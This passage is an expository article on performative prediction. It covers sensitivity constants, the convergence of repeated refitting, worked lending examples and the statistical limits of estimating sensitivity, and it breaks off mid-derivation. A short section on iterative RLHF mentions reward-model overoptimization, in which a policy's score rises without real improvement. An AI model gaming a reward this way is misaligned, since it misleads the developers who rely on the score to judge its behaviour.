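# Estimating how strongly data respond to a model update, and whether RLHF could be monitored this way

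## How a deployed model changes the data it is refitted on

Performative prediction is the part of machine learning theory that studies predictions that change what they predict. In the usual example, a bank estimates each applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some people default who would have managed at the ordinary rate. When the bank later refits its model to its repayment records, those records already reflect the old model's influence. The example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the field its mathematical form.

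The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that customers may also deliberately change their payment patterns once they know that a model scores them. The bank could perhaps handle the interest rate's effect on default by predicting default at a given rate. Deliberate changes are harder to handle because they undo the correlations that the model learned from past customers.

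Institutions usually handle changing data by refitting their models. When a deployed model influences the data, each refitted model changes the data again. Repeated refitting may converge, cycle or diverge, depending largely on how strongly the data respond to a change in the model.

### Distribution maps and stable points

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that fitting adjusts. The distribution map, D, maps each θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. For the bank, one data point z is a borrower's financial features and the outcome of the loan. Ordinary supervised learning treats D as constant, which here means assuming that the same sort of people borrow, and default at the same rates, whatever the bank predicts.

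The map covers only performative effects, meaning changes in the data that deployment causes. It excludes, for example, a recession that raises defaults under every model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares its main title with the founding paper, explains that the map also has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. This is a considerable idealization for lending, since someone who defaulted under last year's rates has a worse credit record this year.

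A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ fits data point z. Repeated risk minimization is then the obvious procedure: deploy a model, collect the data it produces, find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, deploy that one, and repeat. The retraining map, G, stands for one round of this:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θₜ).

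A performatively stable point is a model θ* with G(θ*) = θ*. If the bank deploys θ* and refits, it gets θ* again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never provide evidence against it. Another model might still do better on the data that it would produce.

A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difference. The chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1, and the model forecasts ½ + θX. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the stable model has θ = 0.125, and its forecasts match the true chances exactly. But the squared error after deployment is lowest near θ = 0.167. That model's forecasts are too extreme, but deploying it moves the chance of heads further from ½, which makes the tosses easier to predict. If repeated refitting converges, it converges to the stable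 model.

To express how strongly the data respond, one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. (Think of two piles of earth and the cheapest way to reshape one into the other.) If every borrower's debt rises by 200 dollars, the distribution of debts has moved by exactly 200 dollars. The sensitivity, ε, is the smallest constant such that

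W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′,

where the bars denote ordinary Euclidean distance between parameters. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, put it in a phrase: "Similar models lead to similar distributions." At ε = 0 the model has no influence on the data at all. Other authors use the word sensitivity for related but different quantities; here it always has this meaning.

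### When refitting settles

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues bounds how far apart two refitted models can be, given how far apart the deployed ones were:

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

The contraction factor ρ = εβ/γ combines the sensitivity ε with two properties of the loss. The smoothness β limits how much the loss gradient with respect to the parameters can change per unit of movement in a data point. The strong convexity γ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss in the parameters. When the curvature is larger, a given change in the gradient moves the minimum less. So ε bounds how much the data change when the model changes, multiplying by β bounds the resulting change in the gradient, and dividing by γ bounds how far the fitted model moves.

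If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of refitting multiplies the distance to it by ρ or less. Reducing the distance to a hundredth of its initial value therefore takes at most 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 21 at ρ = 0.8 and 459 at ρ = 0.99.

The two-step proof uses the average loss gradient at G(θ′), where θ and θ′ are two deployed models and G(θ) and G(θ′) are their refits.

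1. Measured on the data from D(θ), the average gradient is zero at G(θ), because that is where the average loss is lowest. Strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from there. At G(θ′) its size is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖.
2. Measured on the data from D(θ′), the gradient at G(θ′) is zero. Switching the data from D(θ′) to D(θ) can change an average gradient by at most β times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two, which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖.

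The same gradient is thus at least the first quantity and at most the second, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality. (This version assumes the best model is not on the edge of the permitted range; the full proof also covers models on the edge.) Convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. A map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

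Measuring the parameters in different units does not bring ρ under the threshold, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) observe in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Doubling the parameter scale halves ε, but it also halves β and divides γ by four, so ρ does not change. One can therefore tell little about convergence from ε without knowing the loss that goes with it.

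Refitting is guaranteed to settle when ρ < 1, but it often settles even when this condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from records of 18,357 people, in which applicants adjust three of their ten features in response to the bank's model. Of the values of ε they tried, only 0.01 met the condition, but refitting also settled at other small values. It failed to settle when ε was large. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran the simulator at ε = 100, roughly ten thousand times the threshold, and refitting still approached a stable point when they deployed the updated model only occasionally.

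In the worst case, though, nothing in the theorem is spare. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each assumption:

- Without strong convexity, refitting can fail however weak the feedback is. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let deployment produce the outcome y = εθ. The loss is then a straight line with no bottom, so the slightest tilt sends the best model to one end of the range, and the next round sends it back to the other.
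- If the gradient is not smooth in the data, a strongly convex loss can also send the refitted model back and forth between two values forever.
- If ε is γ/β or more, there are problems with perfectly well-behaved losses on which refitting never settles.

A jump in the distribution map is an extreme case, because no finite ε bounds how strongly the data respond to a change in θ. Suppose a model predicts an outcome as θ, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is below ½. Repeated refitting makes θ alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

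### A worked example

For their experiments, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a small problem that can be solved by hand. Deploying θ produces data z from a normal distribution with mean μ + εθ and variance σ², and the loss function is ½(z − θ)². For example, z could be the bank's loss on a loan, in hundreds of dollars, and θ its forecast of the average loss. If the forecast had no influence, the bank would lose μ per loan on average. Each extra dollar of forecast loss leads the bank to raise interest rates, which adds ε dollars to the average loss.

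All the constants are easy to find. The gradient of the loss is θ − z, which changes by one unit per unit of z and by one unit per unit of θ, so β = γ = 1. Two normal distributions with the same variance differ only by a shift, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is the difference in their means, ε|θ − θ′|. Hence ρ = ε. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, so the next model is

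G(θ) = μ + εθ.

Set μ = 1 and start at θ₀ = 0.

| Round | Model at ε = 0.8 | Model at ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 25.96 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 186.69 |
| Limit | 5 | none |

At ε = 0.8 the forecasts approach μ/(1 − ε) = 5. The bank ends up correctly predicting a loss of 500 dollars per loan, although the loss would be 100 dollars if its forecasts had no influence. Its forecasts cause four fifths of the loss, and the bank could not tell this from its records.

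At ε = 1.2, each step is larger than the last and the forecasts grow without limit. The equation θ = 1 + 1.2θ has the solution θ = −5, so a stable point exists, but refitting moves the forecast away from −5 unless it starts exactly there. At ε = 1, the forecast rises by 1 every round and there is no stable point.

With a small change to the example, refitting can converge even when ρ is well above 1. Suppose the mean stays at μ whatever the bank deploys, but the standard deviation is 1 + 3|θ|. The sensitivity ε and ρ are then both 3√(2/π), or about 2.4. Refitting still reaches μ in a single round, because the best forecast is the mean, which has not moved. ε is large because it measures every change in the data, including changes that don't affect the fitted model.

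### The same loop in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make a language model behave as people want, can contain a loop of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples written by people. They then show people several of the model's responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to these preference judgments. The reward model gives any response a score. Finally, they train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a distribution over responses to a prompt, to achieve a high average score minus a penalty. The penalty is τ, the KL coefficient, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started as. As training changes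 the policy, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a cause of overoptimization, in which the policy's score rises without the policy getting better. One remedy is to collect new judgments on the current policy's responses and refit the reward model to them. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies this iterative version, in which the current policy determines the reward model's next training data and the refitted reward model shapes the next policy.

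### An assumed constant

Whoever refits a model chooses the loss and can usually work out β and γ from it, at least over the range of data that turns up. The sensitivity ε depends on how people respond to the model, whether they are borrowers, drivers, patients or the people who judge a chatbot's answers. In the credit simulator, ε was known because the builders had written it into the rule by which applicants change their features. A real bank has no such rule. Perdomo and colleagues expect the distribution map to be unknown to the decision maker, and the theorem assumes a bound on its sensitivity.

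Six years later, this line of theory still relies on the assumption. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) develop confidence regions for repeatedly refitted models. They also assume ε-sensitivity, though they say the map is generally unknown. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the requirement that models influence data only weakly and smoothly "patently false in practice", because doctors and schools often act when a prediction crosses a cutoff, which changes the data abruptly. Their method avoids the requirement by choosing at random among several models, since finding a single stable one can be computationally intractable when ρ is above 1.

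In the worked example, ε is easily found by dividing the model's second step, 0.64, by its first, 0.8. This calculation relies on exact averages, a single parameter, a straight-line response and nothing else changing. A bank or an AI developer has finite samples and models with many parameters, and its users change for reasons of their own. It also observes D(θ) only for the models it has deployed, whereas ε has to hold for every pair of models, including those nobody has tried.

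## The different quantities called sensitivity

In the worked example with ε = 0.8, the number 0.8 describes five things. It is the sensitivity ε, the rate at which the data move near any one deployed forecast, and the rate at which the next forecast moves. It is also the rate at which the loss on a single loan rises with the forecast, because each extra dollar of forecast adds 80 cents to that loss. Finally, it limits the bank's effect on the average loss. If the bank may change its forecast by at most 100 dollars, it can change the average loss by at most 80 dollars.

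These quantities agree only because the example is simple. In a more realistic system, a good estimate of one can be a very bad estimate of another.

### The global constant and the local one

The sensitivity ε is the supremum, over all pairs of models, of the distance between their data distributions divided by the distance between the models.

An equivalent definition uses averages, which are easier to observe than distances between distributions. Let g be any function of a data point whose value changes by at most L per unit of distance. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) uses the standard duality result that a map is ε-sensitive exactly when the average of every such g changes by at most εL‖θ − θ′‖ between any two deployments. Measuring the change in one such average therefore gives a lower bound on ε. If the average loss per loan rises by 60 dollars after the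 bank raises its forecast by 100, then ε is at least 0.6. It could be far larger, because some other function of the data, or some other pair of models, may have changed more.

A bound on ε makes it possible to bound the loss of models that nobody has deployed. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, use this to rule out bad models without trying them. From the data that θ produced, one can compute the loss that θ′ would have had on those data. The loss of θ′ after its own deployment differs from this by at most L_z ε‖θ − θ′‖, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. They describe ε for a traffic app as roughly proportional to the number of users.

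Refitting converges from every starting point if the global bound ρ < 1 holds, but little is guaranteed once ρ exceeds 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that when ρ is slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard in the worst case. PPAD is a class of fixed-point problems, including computing Nash equilibria, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

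The local sensitivity of the data at θ is the limit, as θ′ approaches θ, of the same ratio of distances. If the set of permitted parameters is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two models, ε is the supremum of all the local sensitivities. A single local sensitivity is again only a lower bound on ε.

A simulated lending market from Gao and colleagues shows how low that floor can be. A larger θ means higher predicted risk and higher interest rates, which drive away safer borrowers. In their mild setting, the share of borrowers from a high-risk group follows the S-shaped curve 0.8/(1 + e^(−θ)). This share rises by 0.2 per unit of θ at θ = 0, but by only 0.005 at θ = 5. A lender who experimented at θ = 5 would therefore find a response nearly forty times weaker than at θ = 0.

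### The derivative of the retraining map

Whether refitting settles depends on how the fitted model moves, which is a property of G and not of D alone. With d parameters, the derivative of G at θ is a d × d matrix, the Jacobian ∇G(θ). Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith refitted parameter changes as the jth deployed parameter changes. Gao and colleagues derive a formula for it:

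∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹ E[∇ℓ(Z; G(θ)) s(Z)ᵀ], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the refitted model, and s is the distributional score, the gradient of the log-density of D(θ) with respect to θ. The formula follows from the average loss gradient being zero at G(θ). A small change in θ makes some data points more likely and others less likely, as described by the score. The expectation in the formula is the resulting change in the average gradient. The minimum then moves to where the average gradient is zero again.

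In the bank's case, H = 1, the gradient is G(θ) − z, and the score is 0.8(z − G(θ))/σ². The expectation of their product is −0.8, which gives the correct derivative of 0.8.

Since G moves by at most ρ per unit of change in θ, the spectral norm of the Jacobian (the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector) is at most εβ/γ at every model. The Jacobian can be small even when ε is large, because the expectation in the formula reflects only those changes in the data that change the average gradient. Estimating the Jacobian from deployment data takes some work because the score is usually unknown, a problem discussed in a later section.

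### Norm and spectral radius

Suppose the bank now makes two forecasts, one for loans to shops and one for loans to households, each scored by squared error as before. Raising either forecast by a dollar adds 50 cents to the loss on that kind of loan. Raising the household forecast by a dollar also adds 2 dollars to the loss on a shop loan, because higher household rates leave people with less to spend. The Jacobian J is therefore constant, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5).

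The data shift by J times the change in the forecasts, and β = γ = 1. Hence ε, ρ and the norm of J are all equal, at 2.12. This is more than twice the threshold. Yet refitting settles from any starting point. If the household forecast starts one unit away from its stable value and the shop forecast starts exactly right, the errors are:

| Round | Error in shop forecast | Error in household forecast |
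|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.001 |

After k rounds the errors are Jᵏ times the initial errors. The powers of a matrix shrink to zero exactly when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Here it is 0.5. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes the same threshold in games on networks, where each player responds to the neighbours' actions and the successive responses grow without bound if the spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius never exceeds the norm, so a norm below 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

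When G is not linear, its Jacobian at a stable point θ* still approximately describes how small errors around θ* change with each refit. If the Jacobian's spectral radius is below 1, refitting returns to θ* after any small enough disturbance. If it is above 1, some small disturbances grow.

*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the spectral test to a global guarantee for several learners that retrain on shared data. Each entry of its matrix is the most that one learner's next model can move per unit of change in the model deployed by a given learner, itself included. If the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1, joint retraining converges from any starting point. The proof measures each learner's error in its own unit. For example, if the two forecasts are treated as two learners and the shop error is divided by 8, the larger of the two resulting errors falls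 by at least a quarter every round, even though the ordinary length of the error vector doubles at first. In one of the paper's examples, k learners form a ring and each influences the next with strength c. The spectral test needs only c < 1. An older test, based on the square root of the sum of squared entries, needs c√k < 1, so with nine learners it fails once c reaches a third.

The spectral radius of ∇G can mislead when it is monitored far from a stable point. The Jacobian may differ from round to round there, and the spectral radius of a product can exceed the product of the spectral radii. If the Jacobian alternated between J and its transpose, both with spectral radius 0.5, errors would grow about 4.5-fold every two rounds. Norms avoid this problem because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. A spectral radius of 0.5 is therefore good evidence that errors will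 shrink when the model is near its stable point, but much weaker evidence while the model is still changing.

### The effect of a prediction on one person

Another line of work starts from individuals. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the quantity

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks an intervention. People who happen to receive a high prediction may differ from others in many ways, and the quantity leaves those differences out.

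In the simplest version, the outcome is g(x) + αŷ plus noise, so α is the change in the outcome per unit of change in the prediction. Suppose a predictor that ignores α is fitted to data from one deployment, and a different model is then deployed. With the loss ½(prediction − outcome)², the fitted predictor's average loss rises by ½α² times the mean squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions.

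To get from α to ε one needs to know the features. If the bank predicts with a linear model θᵀx, changing the parameters by δ changes a customer's outcome by αδᵀx, which is larger for customers with larger features. The retraining map is simpler. A least-squares refit recovers the coefficients that best fit g, call them b, plus α times the deployed ones:

G(θ) = b + αθ.

The Jacobian is α times the identity matrix, regardless of the number of features or their units. Refitting converges from any starting point when α is between −1 and 1. In this special case, a good estimate of the individual effect is enough to tell whether refitting will converge.

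This special case, however, assumes that α is the same for everyone, that predictions do not change anyone's features, and that each outcome depends only on that person's own prediction. The last assumption fails for the navigation system that Kehrenberg and colleagues use as an example, where drivers who follow the fastest predicted route congest it. In an experiment, changing the predicted times of individual drivers could have almost no effect on their journeys, even though changing everyone's predictions would jam the road.

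### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had a different purpose. They wanted a measure of a digital platform's influence that competition authorities could use without first having to define the market. Let U be a set of people, z(u) person u's data at present, and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the firm took action f. Performative power is

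P = the supremum, over actions f in a stated set F, of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Whoever conducts the audit chooses U, F and the distance. For a video platform, U could be the viewers, and the distance could be the change in hours they spend on radical content. U could also be the people who make the videos, with a distance that reflects the burden of changing their work. P is the largest average change in the data that the firm could cause from its current position, measured in the units of the data. Unlike ε, P is not a rate, because the change in the data is not divided by a change in the model.

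P is a supremum over the actions in F, so the measured effect of any one action is a lower bound on P. A randomized experiment on search engines, discussed later, uses this fact. P also limits how much a firm can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues prove that if F contains all of a firm's possible models, fitting to past data yields a loss at most 4L_zP above the lowest that any of those models could achieve once deployed.

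P is at least as large as the shift in Wasserstein-1 distance (W₁) that any action in F causes. W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the old distribution into the new one, and pairing each person's present data with the same person's data under f is one way of moving it. P can be much larger than the W₁ shift. If a platform turned half its viewers from news to sport and the other half from sport to news, every viewer would have changed, but total viewing figures would be the same, and so would a model refitted to them.

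Low power for every single firm doesn't make joint refitting safe. Take ten banks that lend to the same borrowers, and let each unit of one bank's forecast add 0.12 to the common average loss. A bank that refitted alone would settle almost at once. If all ten start from the same forecast and refit every round, they move together, the slope is 1.2, and the forecasts grow without limit. (In the terms of Mahrous and Di Pietro, a ten-by-ten matrix filled with 0.12 has spectral radius 1.2.)

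### A jump, a change in spread and a change of units

In the earlier example of a jump at ½, the forecasts 0.49 and 0.51 produce distributions a distance of 1 apart, so the ratio is 50. For 0.499 and 0.501 it is 500, and it grows without limit as the two forecasts approach ½ from opposite sides. The local sensitivity, however, is zero at every model except ½ itself. Refitting alternates between the forecasts 1 and 0, and the Jacobian is zero at both. A monitor of the Jacobian would therefore show zero, the most reassuring value possible, in every round of a cycle that never ends. The formula of Gao and colleagues does not apply at the jump because it assumes that the density changes smoothly. An audit of performative power would give P = 1, provided that F includes a model on the other side of the threshold.

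Cutoffs are common in practice, but they cause a jump of this kind only when a small change in the model moves many people across the line at once, for instance because they all receive the same forecast. Suppose a school tutors pupils whose predicted risk of dropping out exceeds 50 percent. If the predicted risks are well spread out, a small change in the model moves only a few pupils across the line, and the overall distribution hardly changes.

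The earlier example in which deployment changes only the spread of the data has the opposite problem, because ε is about 2.4 but G is constant. In the formula for the Jacobian, the loss gradient has opposite signs at equal distances above and below the mean, while the score for a change in spread has the same sign on both sides. Their product therefore averages to zero.

However, this depends on what the bank fits. Suppose it sets its reserves by fitting the 95th percentile of losses instead of the mean. The refitted value is then μ plus 1.645 standard deviations, or μ + 1.645(1 + 3|θ|). This rises by almost 5 for each unit of θ above zero, so refitting diverges, even though the borrowers, the distribution map and ε are the same as before. Measuring the data's response therefore can't settle whether refitting converges unless we also know which loss the refit minimizes.

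If the bank recorded its forecast in dollars and kept the loan data in hundreds of dollars, ε in the worked example would fall from 0.8 to 0.008, but ρ, as explained earlier, would not change. However, ρ is sure to stay the same only if the units of all parameters change by the same factor. In the example with two forecasts, suppose the bank records the shop forecast in units of 800 dollars and keeps the household forecast in hundreds of dollars. The norm of the Jacobian drops from 2.12 to 0.64, which is low enough to prove convergence, but ρ rises from 2.12 to about 36. The spectral radius stays at 0.5 because a change of units does not alter eigenvalues.

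*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) objects to measuring a model update by the change in parameters, because people respond to a model's predictions. This seems right for neural networks, where swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. The paper instead defines sensitivity by comparing the change in the data with the mean squared difference between predictions. This definition lets it prove convergence for networks whose loss is not convex in the parameters, but it has to replace W₁ with the χ² divergence, a stricter measure that is infinite when one distribution produces data that the other never does.

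### A guarantee, a warning or an audit

The table compares the five quantities in these cases. "Jump" is the forecast with a threshold at ½, and "spread only" is the bank that fits the mean.

| Quantity | Jump | Spread only | Depends on parameter units? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ε | infinite | 2.4 | yes | With β and γ: is refitting sure to settle from any start? |
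| Local sensitivity of the data | 0 except at ½ | 2.4 | yes | How fast do the data move near this model? |
| Jacobian of G | 0 except at ½ | 0 | its norm does, its spectral radius does not | Near a stable point: would a small disturbance die out? |
| Effect on an individual's average outcome | 0 unless the prediction crosses ½ | 0 | no | What would happen to this person under another prediction? |
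| Performative power P | 1 if F crosses ½ | positive | no, for a fixed set of actions | How much can this firm change people's data? |

Which errors are acceptable also depends on the question. A guarantee requires an upper bound on ε that holds for every pair of models, so an underestimate is useless. An audit needs only a lower bound on P, because measuring the effect of one action well shows that the platform has at least that much influence.

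A warning is harder to give because it requires an estimate of the spectral radius close to a stable point, accurate in both directions and precise enough to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. With a single parameter, an error halves in about seven rounds at 0.9 and doubles in about seven at 1.1, but sampling noise can easily hide the difference over a single round. Even a perfect estimate would not reveal a jump a little further away.

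## What a handful of deployments can and cannot show

Suppose the bank has tried two forecasts, 0 and 1, and the average loss per loan was 1.0 under the first and 1.8 under the second, all in hundreds of dollars. The change in the average gives a lower bound on the sensitivity, so ε is at least 0.8 regardless of what happens under other forecasts.

The tightest bound from any pair of deployed models uses the full distance between their distributions:

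ε ≥ W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) / ‖θ − θ′‖.

Ten deployments give 45 such ratios, and the largest is the best lower bound on ε. If a consultant had told the bank that ε was at most 0.5, two deployments would be enough to refute the claim. But no finite number of deployments could confirm that ε is at most 0.9. Suppose the bank also tries forecasts of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the average losses lie exactly on a line with slope 0.8. The average loss could still stay at 1.8 for every forecast from 1 to 1.9 and then rise to 2.6 by the time the forecast reaches 2. Such a map fits all six observations, and its ε is at least 8.

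ε is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that nobody can bound such a constant from above while some points remain unsampled, because it depends on the fastest change anywhere in the space. A lower confidence bound is possible even with noisy measurements. For each candidate constant, a test checks whether any function that changes no faster than the candidate allows comes close enough to the measured averages. The smallest candidate not rejected is the bound. Keslin proves that as sampled points accumulate, the test eventually rejects any candidate below the true constant. If each of the bank's first two averages has a standard error of 0.1, a simple version of this test gives a 95 percent lower confidence bound of 0.57 for ε.

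To get an upper bound, the bank must assume something about forecasts it never tried. It could assume a limit on curvature, which rules out sudden climbs like the one between 1.9 and 2. Even then, the number of deployments needed is discouraging. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove lower limits on how many measurements any method needs. The details are in Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023). Let a model have p parameters, each ranging over an interval of length M, and let no second derivative of the measured quantity exceed K. To guarantee an error of at most a for every such function, a method needs at least

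(MK / 20a)ᵖ

exact measurements. Here each measurement is a deployment. With ten parameters and a equal to a hundredth of MK, that makes 9.8 million deployments. The constant 20 is not the best possible, but the exponent is, since the thesis also gives a method whose needs grow at the same rate. Halving the permitted error thus multiplies the requirement by 1,024 when there are ten parameters. If the measurements contain Gaussian noise and the models are random draws, the exponent rises from p to p + 4.

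These limits apply to ε too. When deployment only shifts a one-dimensional outcome, ε equals the Lipschitz constant of the mean, so a method that could estimate ε from a handful of deployments for every map could also estimate that constant from a handful. The bounds that Jagadeesan and colleagues place on untried models do not remove these limits, because computing them requires knowing ε.

### Two samples from the same distribution

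So far the bank has known each distribution almost exactly, but in practice it has only a sample of borrowers from each deployment. The obvious estimate of the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions is the distance between the two samples. This estimate is positive even when the model has no effect, because two samples from the same distribution never coincide. Each point in one sample has to move at least as far as the nearest point in the other. With 10,000 points per sample, that distance is tiny in one dimension but large in twenty, where the points are sparse.

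If data have d features and a density, and d is more than 2, the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and its source shrinks like n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach (2017) credit this basic result to Dudley (1968) in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*. Fournier and Guillin (2013) give bounds that hold at any sample size in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. The error of an ordinary average shrinks faster, like n^(−1/2). For n = 10,000 and d = 20, n^(−1/d) is 0.63, while n^(−1/2) is 0.01. Halving the Wasserstein error with 20 features would take about a million times as many borrowers.

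These factors still have to be multiplied by a constant that depends on how spread out the data are. For data spread evenly over a twenty-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a bound based on the volume of a ball shows that two samples of 10,000 points are on average at least 0.73 apart. By comparison, two random points in that cube are only about 1.8 apart.

Dividing by a small update magnifies the sampling error. If the parameters moved by 0.1, the estimated ratio is at least 7.3 even when the data do not respond at all. With a true ε of 0.8, the real shift would be 0.08, about a ninth of the sampling error. Taking the largest of many ratios increases the error further, because the largest ratio tends to come from two models that happen to be close together. Huang notes that the classical estimator of a Lipschitz constant, which uses the largest slope between any two measurements, can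 become extremely large when the measurements are noisy.

A different estimator would do almost no better in the worst case. *On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) proves that estimating the distance between two distributions is almost as hard as estimating the distributions themselves, with error measured in that distance. The data may be easier than the worst case, though. Weed and Bach show that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be far below the number of recorded features. If a borrower's twenty features were all functions of income, age and debt, the relevant factor would be 10,000^(−1/3), or 0.046.

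### What to measure instead

The simplest precaution is a same-model baseline. The bank randomly splits the borrowers from a single deployment into two groups and computes the distance between the groups. The distance between two deployments is evidence of a change only if it clearly exceeds this baseline, computed with equal sample sizes.

A baseline is a sound way to test whether the data changed, but subtracting it gives a poor estimate of the size of the change. In the cube example, a real shift of 0.08 raises the expected distance between the samples by at most about 0.004. Matched points are already far apart, mostly in directions other than that of the shift, so a small shift adds little to the distance between them. After subtraction, the bank would estimate a ratio of 0.04 when the true ratio is 0.8.

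A more cautious correction subtracts the largest error that noise could have caused from the measured change before dividing, and sets negative results to zero. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) estimates slopes this way when the noise has a known limit. The result is a valid lower bound on the true slope, but it is zero whenever noise could account for the whole measured change.

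Another remedy is to project the data, reducing each data point to its position along one direction. Projection never lengthens a distance, so the projected ratio is still a lower bound on ε. Its sampling error shrinks like n^(−1/2). Suppose the shift of 0.08 affects a single feature and the bank knows which one. For the same borrowers and the same small update that made the full distance useless, comparing that feature's mean across the two samples of 10,000 gives a ratio of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.04.

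The catch is that the bank has to know where to look. There are two standard ways to avoid choosing a direction:

- The sliced distance averages over all directions, which dilutes a change that occurs in only one. A shift in one feature out of twenty shrinks to about 18 percent of its size.
- The max-sliced distance uses the direction in which the samples differ most. It preserves a pure shift in full, but someone has to find the direction, and a change spread over many directions will look smaller in any single one.

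*Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* (2022) proves the n^(−1/2) rate for both the average-sliced and max-sliced distances when the data are log-concave, a class that includes normal distributions. It also analyses the heuristic usually used to find the worst direction. *Sharp bounds for max-sliced Wasserstein distances* (2024) gives error bounds for the worst direction that do not depend on the number of features. *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020) keeps several dimensions at once to detect changes that a single direction would show poorly.

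Another option is to blur the data by adding Gaussian noise to every point. *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (Larsson, Park and Wiesel, 2025) proves that this restores the n^(−1/2) rate even for a stricter distance designed for data that unfold over time. But the blurring hides changes much smaller than the width of the noise.

If the bank only wants to know whether refitting will settle, it can ignore most of the distribution and measure the change in the average loss gradient. At any fixed model this change is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖, as in the convergence proof, so

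‖change in average gradient‖ / (γ‖θ − θ′‖) ≤ ρ.

A value above 1 refutes the claim that ρ is below 1. With squared error on all twenty features, the change in the gradient is the same size as the change in the means. Its sampling error in the cube example is about 0.018, which is small enough to detect a shift of 0.08. However, the measurement applies to only one loss function, so a bank that switched from fitting the mean to fitting the 95th percentile would have to repeat the measurement.

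These estimates all assume the two samples contain different people. If the bank can follow the same people, it can pair each person's new record with their old one. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) use the fact that if m of n people changed, the distance between the two samples is at most m/n times its largest possible value. They found that 1,816 of 60,147 German residents who lost their jobs in 2012, or 3 percent, had at least one changed feature fourteen days later. Unlike the ratios above, this method gives an upper bound on a shift, though only for the sample and only for the model that was deployed. The bound also counts every change, and newly unemployed people's records change for many reasons besides a prediction.

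### The sequence of refitted models

The cheapest estimator needs no comparison of datasets, because the bank already has a list of its past models. In the worked example, dividing the second step by the first gave ε exactly. With finite samples the forecasts instead follow

θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ + noise,

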